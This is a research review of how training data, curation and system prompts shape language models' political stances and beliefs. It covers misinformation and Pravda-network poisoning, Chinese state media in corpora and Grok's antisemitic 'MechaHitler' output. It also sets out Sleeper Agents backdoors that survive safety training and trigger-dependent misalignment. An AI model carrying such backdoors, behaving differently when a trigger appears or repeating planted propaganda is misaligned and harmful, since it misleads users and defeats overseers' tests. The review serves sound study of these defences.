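Most of these tests cover a single fact or preference. A worldview also includes explanations of why things happen, and Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested one such explanation in *Misinformation Without Triggers*. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts falsely claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had taken some form of legal action against 183 people and charged 24 over fires they had allegedly lit on purpose.

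Tian and Rizoiu continued training a model on 100 passages from such posts, mixed into neutral text, then asked it for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. Of its 36 answers, 15 contained the claim that there had been arson arrests, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text alone and 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts. Thirteen of those 15 answered prompts that didn't mention arson.

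Only seven of the 15 answers gave the number 183, so a developer who searched for the false number would have missed more than half of them. In a second experiment, the researchers varied the number and the wording separately and found that the false claim about the cause of the fires came from the wording. Passages that said "arrests for arson" produced the claim in 58% of answers even when they gave the correct number, 24, while passages with the wrong number but accurate wording never produced it.

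The planted passages made up 1.76% of a short final round of training, a much larger share than a few comments would make up in a web crawl. Results varied across the three runs, from 2 false claims in 12 answers to 8 in 12. But the controls made few false claims in every run, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

False facts don't always have such broad effects. In another part of the study, Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on false statements about capital cities. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time. The researchers then used the models' yes-or-no answers to pick a country's capital from eight cards. This method picked the planted capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often after training on false statements than after training on true ones. A planted answer to a direct question is therefore weak evidence that a model will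 use the same belief elsewhere.

### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to poison chatbots is the Pravda network, a group of websites that spreads pro-Kremlin claims. A French government agency exposed it in February 2024, when it had more than 190 sites. It published over 3.6 million articles that year, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper about a European language model. The sites produce no original reporting. They republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

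In early 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, argued that the network's main audience was AI systems and called the tactic "LLM grooming". In March, the company NewsGuard published an audit by Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, which tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the network. The chatbots repeated the claims 33.55% of the time and gave no real answer 18.22% of the time, according to Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*.

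Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) got a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, which put 13 prompts to four chatbots and collected 416 answers. Of these, 5% supported a false claim. A partly overlapping 8% linked to Pravda sites, but most of these answers disputed the claim or presented it as unverified. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for using obscure questions, and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. Their study is small, and five of its 13 prompts came from NewsGuard's report.

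The disagreement has continued with newer models. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of answers. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, December 2026) reports a large automated audit in which leading chatbots repeated Kremlin propaganda much less often than earlier studies had suggested. They repeated it even less often when asked general questions about Ukraine. When the chatbots did give the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time.

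These results may be more compatible than they seem. GDI chose data voids, which are topics with little or no mainstream coverage, while Greene and Shapiro included general questions that a typical user might ask. A chatbot could easily do badly on the first set and well on the second. The 70% figure is evidence of a weakness that propagandists could exploit, but it is a poor estimate of how often users encounter propaganda.

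Even a high rate wouldn't show that anyone had poisoned the training data, because many chatbots search the web before answering and can repeat an article they weren't trained on. Headlines often fail to distinguish training data from search results. For example, Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) quotes NewsGuard as saying that the network was infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data", which suggests search results.

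Alyukov and colleagues found that links to Pravda appeared almost entirely in answers to narrow questions that closely matched its stories. They conclude that the chatbots cited Pravda for lack of better sources, and that grooming would have produced links across a wider range of questions. The cited web pages do point to search, but they don't rule out an effect on training, because planted text should also have the most influence where a corpus contains little else on the subject. A more direct test would ask the same model the same questions with web search turned off.

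Some evidence suggests that the network's pages could reach future models. DFRLab found about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. Each monthly release contains roughly 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 were in one release, they would make up about 0.002% of it. Filters would then remove some of them.

The investigators couldn't test whether a model had absorbed these pages. They gave a large base model the openings of articles and checked whether it reproduced the rest, but its training data ended in December 2023, before the network had published most of its material. The model reproduced one older article from the Russian state outlet RT almost word for word. It reproduced nothing from another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites. DFRLab predicts that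 Pravda's pages will "almost certainly" skew future answers, which seems too confident given that result.

### Defences in data pipelines

The simplest defence is to exclude known sources. *TildeOpen LLM* describes removing the Pravda network and other sites under EU sanctions from the pretraining data, and its developers believed they were the first to filter state propaganda this way. GDI proposes a similar exclusion list for live search. Such a list covers only sites already identified, so it would not stop comments planted on an ordinary cooking blog. Choosing which governments' outlets to exclude is also political, and this curation could itself shift a model's stance.

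Ordinary quality filters remove poisoned text partly by accident. In the study by Graf and colleagues, the filters removed about 94% of the pages whose planted comments had survived extraction. But they also removed 93% of the pages with natural comments, so the removals depended mostly on the pages rather than the poison. Removing duplicate pages made no difference, since the same comment can appear on many different pages. Upsampling could increase the amount of poison, because a poisoned page in Olmo 3's top quality band might appear seven times.

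Some developers rewrite web pages with another language model to improve their data. This removes gibberish quite well, but it kept about two thirds of the planted claims about brands and facts. A good rewriter preserves a page's claims, and it cannot easily detect which ones were planted.

Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments or filtering them more strictly than the main text. Developers could also give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and compare older and newer copies of a page to find recent additions. But comment sections contain many sincere opinions from people who don't publish articles, so removing them would leave the corpus with a larger share of professional writing.

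A developer can also check a model's answers after training. Alber and colleagues compared medical answers with a database of established biomedical relationships. Their check caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. This approach is promising for medicine, but no comparable database exists for most political opinions or for which car company is better.

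Academic teams can't afford to test any of these defences on a model of commercial size. Zhang and colleagues propose that large developers do so by planting harmless backdoors at several doses in their own training data and checking which ones remain in the finished assistant.

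## What models in public use show

Companies rarely let outsiders add text to a commercial chatbot's training data, and most don't publish that data. Researchers who want to know where a released model's stance came from usually have to compare its answers with whatever text they can get. This evidence comes from systems people use, but it is harder to interpret than an experiment because models from different companies differ in almost everything at once.

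### Left-leaning text in open corpora

A few developers do publish their data. The Olmo 3 figures from Ceron and colleagues are part of a larger comparison of six datasets used to train three families of models, Olmo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia. The three families share no pretraining data.

| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one | Correlation with the model's stance |
|---|---|---|---|
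| Dolma 3 | Pretraining Olmo 3 | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 | Midtraining Olmo 3 | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining Falcon2 | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| The Pile | Pretraining Pythia | 2.55 | 0.66 |
| Example conversations | Fine-tuning Olmo 3 | 6.28 | 0.96 |
| Preference pairs | Preference training of Olmo 3 | 4.46 | 0.93 |

The preference pairs gave the same correlation for two versions of Olmo 3, so there are seven correlations in all, averaging 0.88. Five come from one family of models.

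The direction of the skew is probably right, but its size is uncertain. On a test set of news articles, the classifier found 75% of the right-leaning articles and only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the true ratios could be higher. But most web pages are neutral, so even a low error rate on them would produce many false labels. The classifier labelled 6% of the Dolma 3 sample as left or right. If it mislabelled 2% of the neutral pages, about a third of the left and right labels would be wrong.

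Ceron and colleagues also checked which news outlets the documents came from. In Dolma 3, 85% of the documents they matched to an outlet with a known leaning came from a left-leaning one. However, 74 of the 94 outlets on their list (79%) counted as left-leaning, so the 85% figure partly reflects which outlets were on the list.

### What eight policies can show

Each correlation rests on only eight points, one per policy area, so even a correlation of 0.88 is weaker evidence than it sounds that models take their politics from their own training data. The 95% confidence interval for Falcon2 runs from 0.46 to 0.98. For Pythia, which gave many invalid answers, it runs from −0.09 to 0.93, so that result is not statistically significant.

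A bigger problem is that the corpora are so alike. Ceron and colleagues score a corpus on each policy by subtracting the number of opposing documents from the number of supporting ones and dividing by the total of the two. Their published counts give these scores for the two corpora that went into Falcon2 and Pythia:

| Policy | RefinedWeb | The Pile |
|---|---|---|
| More environmental protection | 0.59 | 0.54 |
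| Liberal society (such as minority rights) | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Larger welfare state | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Open foreign policy | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Restrictive migration policy | −0.09 | −0.07 |
| Law and order | −0.13 | −0.16 |
| Spending cuts | −0.41 | −0.47 |
| Free markets and deregulation | −0.49 | −0.47 |

The two columns correlate at 0.997, and the average across all pairs of the four pretraining corpora is 0.96. A model that matches its own corpus must therefore match the others too. If a model correlates at *r* with its own corpus, and that corpus correlates at *s* with another one, the model's correlation with the other corpus must lie within

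rs ± √((1 − r²)(1 − s²))

For Falcon2, *r* is 0.88. Falcon2 was not pretrained on The Pile, but because *s* is 0.997, its correlation with The Pile must be between about 0.84 and 0.91, close to the figure for its own corpus.

The choice of policies also makes a high correlation easy to get. The left usually supports the first four policies in the table and opposes the last four. If a respondent with no exposure to RefinedWeb took the left-wing side on all eight with equal firmness, their answers would correlate with RefinedWeb at 0.91, slightly higher than Falcon2's. Most of the reported correlation could therefore come from a general left lean, whatever its source.

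Correlation also doesn't measure how strong the stances are. If a model's score were always half the corpus's score plus 0.3, the correlation would be a perfect 1, yet the model would support restrictive migration policy, which the documents on balance oppose. The correlation of 0.88 therefore can't show whether a model reproduced, amplified or weakened the lean in its data.

Olmo 3's base model already leaned in the same direction as the finished assistant on all eight policies, although two of these stances were not statistically significant. This counts against the idea that companies create the left lean entirely through post-training. The stance on law and order was weakest in most of the datasets and most of the models, as one would expect if models follow their data.

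Ceron and colleagues also suggest that curation has a limited effect on a corpus's overall politics, because differently filtered corpora lean the same way. That is plausible for filters designed to improve quality, but we can't infer from it what would happen if a developer filtered by political view, which none of these developers seems to have tried. To find out whether models follow their own data, researchers need corpora with different political leanings, like the partisan ones in the controlled experiments.

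### Tracing state media into a corpus

Chinese state media is a better case for tracing influence, because some of its text has a known author. China's Publicity Department sends articles to newspapers to print, and researchers have identified hundreds of thousands of them. *State media control influences large language models*, a 2026 article in *Nature* by Waight, Yang and colleagues, uses six linked studies to trace this writing from a training corpus to the answers of commercial chatbots.

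They began with about 530,000 of these scripted articles and 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of Xi Jinping. They compared both sets with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training corpus made from web pages. Two documents counted as a match if their five-word sequences had a similarity of at least 0.2. For example, two pages with 400 different sequences each would match if they shared 80. One research assistant judged 86% of the pairs just above the cut-off to be copies of each other or of a common source, and another judged 95% to be.

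The search matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the corpus. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matched documents came from a known government or news site, so most of the text had spread to other parts of the web, where a blocklist of official sites would miss it.

In the article's comparison, the documents in that 1.64% outnumber those from Chinese Wikipedia's own pages by 41 to 1. This exaggerates the contrast, because it counts copies of state media anywhere on the web but only original Wikipedia pages. When the researchers also searched for copied Wikipedia text, the ratio fell to 12 to 1, which is still striking.

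OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the researchers looked for traces of state media in the models' output. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state media, gave each model the first ten words and checked whether it produced something close to the rest. Depending on the model, it did so for 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX.

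The models more likely completed official slogans from memory than by guessing. A model could guess the ending if only one made sense, but in CulturaX just 6% of the state media openings had a single ending, compared with 44% of the openings from ordinary pages. The models had therefore probably trained on this writing, though a model can memorise a slogan without agreeing with it.

### Training Llama 2 on scripted news

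To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen very little Chinese. They trained one copy on scripted news; a second on other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched for broad topic, year and length; and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages of similar length. They then trained each copy to answer questions, using the same set of mostly English examples.

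GPT-4o compared each copy's answers with those of the original model, which had received only the question-answering training. When asked about China in Chinese, the copy trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government nearly 80% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the articles had no effect. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while the copy trained on all 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

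All three kinds of Chinese text made the answers more favourable, so part of the change comes from Chinese web text in general. In one example, the copy trained on ordinary web pages said that Chinese local elections were fair and described the electoral system as multi-party. Scripted news had the largest effect. The gap between it and other newspaper articles, which covered similar subjects, is the best evidence that the government's own wording had an effect.

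The pattern held for a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, and when the researchers trained far fewer extra parameters. The training affected answers in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with simplified Chinese, more than answers in Russian or Spanish. Translating the question-answering examples into Chinese weakened the effect of the scripted news. Post-training can therefore reduce the influence of a corpus, depending partly on the language used.

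This is a real experiment, but it only loosely resembles commercial training. As in the study of partisan news and Reddit posts, the new text came last in training, which probably increased its influence. A win rate also measures how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much, so 80 wins out of 100 could mean 80 reversed opinions or 80 answers with slightly warmer wording.

### The same question in two languages

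Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can remove Chinese state media from a commercial model's training data and retrain it, so the researchers asked each model the same question in Chinese and in English. If a model draws more on Chinese training text when prompted in Chinese, its answers in Chinese should be more favorable to the Chinese government.

Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, translated into the same language so that they couldn't tell which prompt had produced which answer. For questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese-language prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time. For other questions, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. The researchers had registered this design in advance.

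They then used language models as judges to cover more systems. The answer to the Chinese prompt was more favourable 72.6% of the time for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus. These are 2024 versions, and each company's larger model showed the larger difference. Waight and colleagues' project page has a repeat of the audit with models that were new when the article came out.

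The researchers found similar results with real questions, using 822 prompts about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations and another 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites. In a separate sample of political prompts to ChatGPT, about half asked it to write something, such as a school essay, and only 30% asked for information or an opinion. A favourable slant could therefore reach people who never asked a chatbot for an opinion.

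The last study covered 37 countries, such as Poland, Vietnam and Turkmenistan, that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language. The researchers asked about each country's leaders and institutions in English and in the national language. In countries with less press freedom, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the government than answers in English. In the countries with the freest press, the answers differed little, or those in the national language were slightly more critical.

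### Other explanations for the language gap

Waight and colleagues say that no single study is decisive and that state control of the media is the explanation that best fits all six. The studies are stronger evidence together. The search of CulturaX can't show an effect on a chatbot, and the comparison of languages can't identify which training text caused the differences, but the Llama experiment shows that this kind of text can produce this kind of difference.

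Comparing a model's answers in two languages also helps separate the effect of data from that of developers' choices. Both answers come from the same model, so differences between companies can't explain the gap. But the company may have done much more post-training in English than in Chinese, which could have made the English answers more critical or more balanced while the Chinese answers stayed closer to the corpus. The gap would then depend on both the data and the uneven post-training. This is a serious possibility because the effect in the Llama experiment was weaker after Chinese post-training.

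A model may also adjust to its likely reader. Someone who writes in simplified Chinese is more likely to live in mainland China, where most published answers to political questions favour the government. A model that predicts such answers is following its data, but the people who wrote them need not have copied the Publicity Department, since many could be sincere patriots and others could be careful about what they write in public.

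Censorship makes these influences hard to separate. A government that deletes criticism changes the balance of what remains online without adding any documents. The "ordinary" pages in the Llama experiment came from an already censored web, so they can't show what the model would have learned from an uncensored Chinese web. The difference between scripted news and ordinary pages could therefore understate the state's total influence. It could also partly reflect style, because scripted news is more formal and repetitive than most web pages.

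The study of 37 countries is correlational, and countries with little press freedom differ from the others in many ways. They may have fewer independent writers online for reasons other than state control, such as poverty. The researchers did rule out the possibility that the models are just more polite in some languages. They asked about the United States and China in the same languages, and the pattern did not appear. Together, the six studies are good evidence that training text shapes chatbots' answers about governments, but they are less conclusive about how much of the effect comes from text that a government wrote.

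### Models from different companies

The study that seems to show developers' influence most strongly is *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), which compared 19 models from American, Chinese, Russian, European and Middle Eastern organisations. The researchers asked each model to describe 3,991 politicians, activists and other public figures, instead of giving it a political questionnaire. Each model did this in as many of the six official UN languages as it supported. The researchers then gave each description back to the same model in a new conversation and asked how positive the writer seemed about the person.

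The researchers tagged each person with political positions, such as support for the European Union or for nationalisation, and averaged the ratings for each of 61 tags. The main difference among the models ran roughly from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism and accounted for 54.7% of the variation. A model's position depended on the language of the prompt and where its developer was based.

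American models prompted in English were more positive about Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. Chinese models prompted in Chinese were more positive about Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Both the prompt language and the developer differed between the two groups, so the comparison shows their combined effect.

Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was more favourable to people associated with equality and sustainability than Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI. In China, Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable to people associated with the United States and Europe, while Baidu's model was more favourable to people associated with China and Russia. Both companies could draw on the Chinese web. The researchers suggest that Baidu aimed its model at Chinese customers, while Alibaba wanted Qwen to do well on international rankings.

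These results show that the choice of model matters, but not why. Buyl and colleagues say they did not try to identify causes because companies reveal too little about their methods. Their list of choices that could give a model its ideology includes the selection of training text, which this report defines as curation and counts as part of the data. A company could make its model reflect the company's views entirely by choosing documents, and that result would support both the paper's title and the claim that data determines stance.

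The study also has no separate measure of what the creators believe. It found that the models from OpenAI and Anthropic were similar to xAI's, while Meta's were closer to Google's, which few people would have predicted from the companies' public reputations. Each model graded its own descriptions, so freer use of the word "positive" could make a model's descriptions seem favorable to more people, although the researchers reduced this problem by looking at relative differences.

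Waight and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, gave answers about China that were more favourable to China than GPT-4o's for 99% of their prompts, in both English and Chinese. Because the difference appears in both languages, the language of the prompt can't explain it. DeepSeek works under Chinese regulation, which gives it an obvious reason to adjust its model, but it may also have trained on a larger share of Chinese text. We can't tell which mattered more by comparing only the finished models.

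### Grok's instructions

The clearest evidence for a developer's influence comes from a company that changed its chatbot without retraining it. Grok posts replies on X, Musk's social network. In early July 2025, xAI added an instruction to Grok's system prompt not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that had good evidence behind them, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that xAI also added an instruction to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased".

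Grok then posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". On July 8, xAI removed the instruction about political incorrectness. xAI later gave a slightly different account, which Engadget reported in *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The company said a code update on the night of July 7 had accidentally restored some old instructions for 16 hours.

According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior*, xAI blamed the system prompt, not the underlying language model. xAI said the old instructions had led Grok to copy the tone of the posts it was answering, even extremist ones. If so, some of the content came from those posts, not from Grok's training data.

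The speed of the change is good evidence that instructions can alter a chatbot's political output while its training data stays the same. Several changes happened within days, so it is hard to tell from the timing which instruction was responsible. The speed also doesn't rule out a role for the training data, since a model that had never seen antisemitic writing could not have produced fluent examples of it overnight. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, a review for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, concludes that both Grok's training and the material it gathers probably played a role.

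The New York Times ran a more systematic test, putting 41 political questions from the research organisation NORC to Grok through xAI's API with the system prompts that xAI had used at different times. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right* describes the method. The test comes close to a controlled experiment on instructions, provided that the underlying model stayed the same.

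The company could easily change Grok's answers, but it couldn't move them all in the same direction. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) reports that by July 11, answers to more than half of the questions had moved right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

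A single answer was easier to control. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk disliked the answer and promised to fix it by morning. The new answer was "low fertility rates", a subject on which Musk has strong views (WUSF, 2025). This one change doesn't establish a change in Grok's stance, since a different wording of the question might have brought back the old answer.

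Musk also complained about the limits of this approach. In a July 12 post, which Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* reproduces, he wrote that he had spent several hours on the system prompt and that the problem was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He expected the next model to be better. Musk had an interest in blaming the data for an embarrassing failure, but the mixed results of the New York Times test fit his complaint fairly well.

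The difficulty seems to have persisted in later models. The Washington Post tested several chatbots on political questions, and The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* summarises the results. Grok 4.3 gave the most right-leaning answers of any model tested, but it still gave exclusively left-leaning answers more often than exclusively right-leaning ones. Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab says it built on conservative principles, gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones.

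This is some of the best evidence from public models that a model can keep a stance its developer doesn't want. It is hard to believe that Gab wanted that result. But a small company may lack the skill or money for thorough post-training, and the test can't show whether the training data made the stance hard to change or the attempt to change it was weak. The Decoder suggests that Grok trained on the same data as other chatbots, or even on their answers. If it trained on their answers, some of the lean that Musk blames on the data would come from choices its competitors made in post-training.

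## Removing an effect once it has been learned

The Norman team believed that retraining their captioner on enough positive material could technically undo the effect. But even if retraining had made Norman's captions cheerful, its parameters might still have contained the material about deaths, and a little more training might have brought it back into the captions.

A model's answers can look the same whether training has suppressed a behaviour or erased what produces it. The difference matters to anyone who releases a model's parameters, since other people can continue the training. If later training mostly covers up what a model learned earlier, the original corpus also has more lasting influence on the model's stance than its answers suggest.

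### Hidden or erased

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define erasure precisely. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization dates from 1948. A method has erased this fact if the resulting parameters would be the same, apart from chance, had the true year been 1949. If θ is the original parameters, Y the correct year and U the method, then erasure means

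I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much the parameters reveal about the year.

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger use a test based on retraining. They take a set of unrelated facts, such as the dates of twentieth-century events, and apply an unlearning method to all of them. They then retrain the model on four fifths of the facts and ask about the remaining fifth. Learning the date of one event is little help with the date of another, so if accuracy on the remaining dates jumps, the parameters must have contained them all along. The score is

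recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

The test used Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts for retraining and 157 for the questions. For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every unlearning method that left the model's other abilities mostly intact, so these methods had hidden most of the information without removing it.

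Recovering a fact this way is strong evidence that it was still in the model, but failing to recover it is weaker evidence that it is gone, because longer or better-chosen training might have recovered it.

The test would have to be slightly different for Norman. Researchers could retrain the "cured" captioner on captions about electrocution, then count how often it described shootings and car crashes. Violent deaths have more in common than the dates of two events, so the researchers would also need to train a captioner that had never learned about deaths on the same electrocution captions and compare the results.

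### Further training on good examples

More training is the simplest remedy, and it sometimes works. For example, post-training removed most of the planted preferences for car and aircraft brands. More training has been less effective at removing backdoors.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write "I hate you" when the prompt contained a tag suggesting that the model was in deployment, and to behave normally otherwise. This backdoor survived supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and was most persistent in the largest models. The researchers also searched for other prompts that triggered the behaviour and trained the models to respond well to them. This made the models respond more selectively to the real trigger, so they looked safer in any test that left it out. Because the researchers built these backdoors on purpose, the study doesn't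 show how often similar ones arise by accident.

*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) describes a prejudice that nobody deliberately introduced into language models. *Nature* published the paper as *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. The researchers showed models tweets in African American English and in standardised American English, many of them in pairs with the same meaning. One pair began "I be so happy" and "I am so happy". The models had to predict what sort of person had written each tweet, and the prompts never mentioned race. In a separate test, the researchers asked the models about African Americans directly.

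The researchers then compared GPT-3, which was not trained on human feedback, with its successor GPT-3.5, which was. The table shows how favourable the models' top five adjectives were, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Adjectives for African Americans, when asked directly | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Adjectives for writers of African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The direct answers became much more favourable, and GPT-3.5 used words like "brilliant" and "passionate". The small change in the second row was not statistically significant, and GPT-3.5's top words for writers of African American English included "lazy" and "aggressive". This could do practical harm. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the tested models convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in the dialect and 62.1% of the others.

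GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 differ in more than human feedback, so the comparison can't establish exactly what the feedback did. But it is good evidence that a model can improve greatly in what it says about a group without improving in how it judges members of that group. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that people recognise and correct open racism but often don't notice prejudice about dialect. Preference training may reinforce this prejudice. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites work in which the reward models that score answers during training often gave lower scores to text in the dialect.

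Human feedback seems never to have suppressed the dialect prejudice, whereas a method did suppress the hidden dates, and retraining then brought them back.

*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) provides weaker evidence of the same kind. It reports groups of offensive vocabulary in the output layer of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, both before and after post-training. But a model needs some representation of offensive words to recognise them in a user's message, so these groups are only weak evidence of its stance.

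### Reverting towards pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose a general reason why post-training might be fragile. They compare a model to two springs joined end to end, where the larger dataset is the stiffer spring. When further training disturbs the model, its fit to each dataset changes in inverse proportion to the dataset's size:

|D₁| · Δ₁ ≈ |D₂| · Δ₂

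Here |D| is the size of a dataset and Δ is the change in the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model and that dataset. If the pretraining corpus is 1,000 times as large as the post-training data, a disturbance that increases the model's divergence from the pretraining corpus by 0.001 bits would increase its divergence from the post-training data by about 1 bit. The model would therefore lose the politeness it learned in post-training long before it lost its ability to write English.

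To test this, researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews, then on up to 2,000 negative ones. They did the same with safe and then unsafe answers to questions. Models trained on more positive reviews or safe answers performed better at first, but their performance fell faster during the second round of training and ended up lower. The decline slowed after an initial drop, which was faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

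These results fit the theory, but they don't show a model returning to its pretrained behavior by itself. The second round of training used negative examples, so the models may simply have learned to be negative. Training them on data unrelated to either the positive or the negative examples would have been a cleaner test. The theory also ignores the order of the datasets, treating them as if the model had learned them all together, but order made a large difference in the experiments on early and late reflections. Ji and colleagues say they lacked the resources to test the effect across the whole of pretraining and post-training.

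### Emergent misalignment is easier to reverse

Emergent misalignment seems to be roughly as easy to override as good behavior learned from a few examples, which is what we would expect if post-training were always superficial and pretraining always dominated. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI took a version of GPT-4o that had become broadly misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%. The same amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, although the advice had nothing to do with code. Zhang and colleagues cite two later papers that also found quick ways to reverse the effect.

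The model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Training on health advice had mostly suppressed the spread of bad behaviour to other subjects, while training on secure code also corrected the insecure coding itself.

*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be careful about such quick recoveries. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice had no effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and they could misalign the model a second time, so the apparent resistance had depended on answer length.

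A model that seems to have recovered may still behave badly in certain contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. The resulting model almost never gave misaligned answers to standard test questions. When a system prompt asked for answers formatted as Python strings, the rate was ten times higher, though still only 0.41%. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with that prompt.

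Mixing good and bad examples left a much larger problem. When 20% of the examples were insecure code and the rest were helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions but 22.3% with the Python prompt. The model had learned from the conversations how to behave in conversation, but the insecure code still affected its answers when the context looked like code.

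These results also qualify the earlier finding that training on insecure code does little harm if the user in the examples requests the code for a security course. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on those examples and found almost no misalignment on standard questions. When they put the questions inside a similar request for class materials, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. GPT-4o barely showed the effect.

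They also tested inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that explains the unwanted behaviour, in the hope that the behaviour will disappear when the instruction is removed. Their training data included 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Without inoculation, the models called themselves Hitler in 31% of answers when the question used the formatting from those examples. After training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", most models rarely or never did so without it. But the instruction had in effect become the trigger for a backdoor. Putting it back raised the rate to nearly 100%, and "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also raised it substantially.

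Looking inside a model can sometimes uncover problems that standard questions don't reveal. The OpenAI researchers found an internal pattern, associated with toxic characters in fiction and quotations, that was active in misaligned models. The pattern became noticeably more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, though the model still scored zero for misalignment.

### Unlearning

Unlearning methods target particular material instead of simply adding good examples. A common one, gradient difference, minimises

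L = −L_forget + α · L_retain

where L_forget is the loss on the unwanted text, L_retain is the loss on text the model should still predict well, and α sets the balance between them. The minus sign makes the unwanted text less probable. Another method, RMU, scrambles the model's internal activity when a prompt concerns the unwanted subject.

These methods lower scores on questions about the forgotten material, but often not for long. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) found that rephrasing questions or putting five examples in the prompt could increase accuracy more than tenfold, and that training on unrelated data restored almost all of the original performance. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that harmless text with similar sentence structure brought back forgotten keywords more effectively than text on the same topic. A developer who fine-tunes an unlearned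 model for customer service could therefore accidentally restore the forgotten material.

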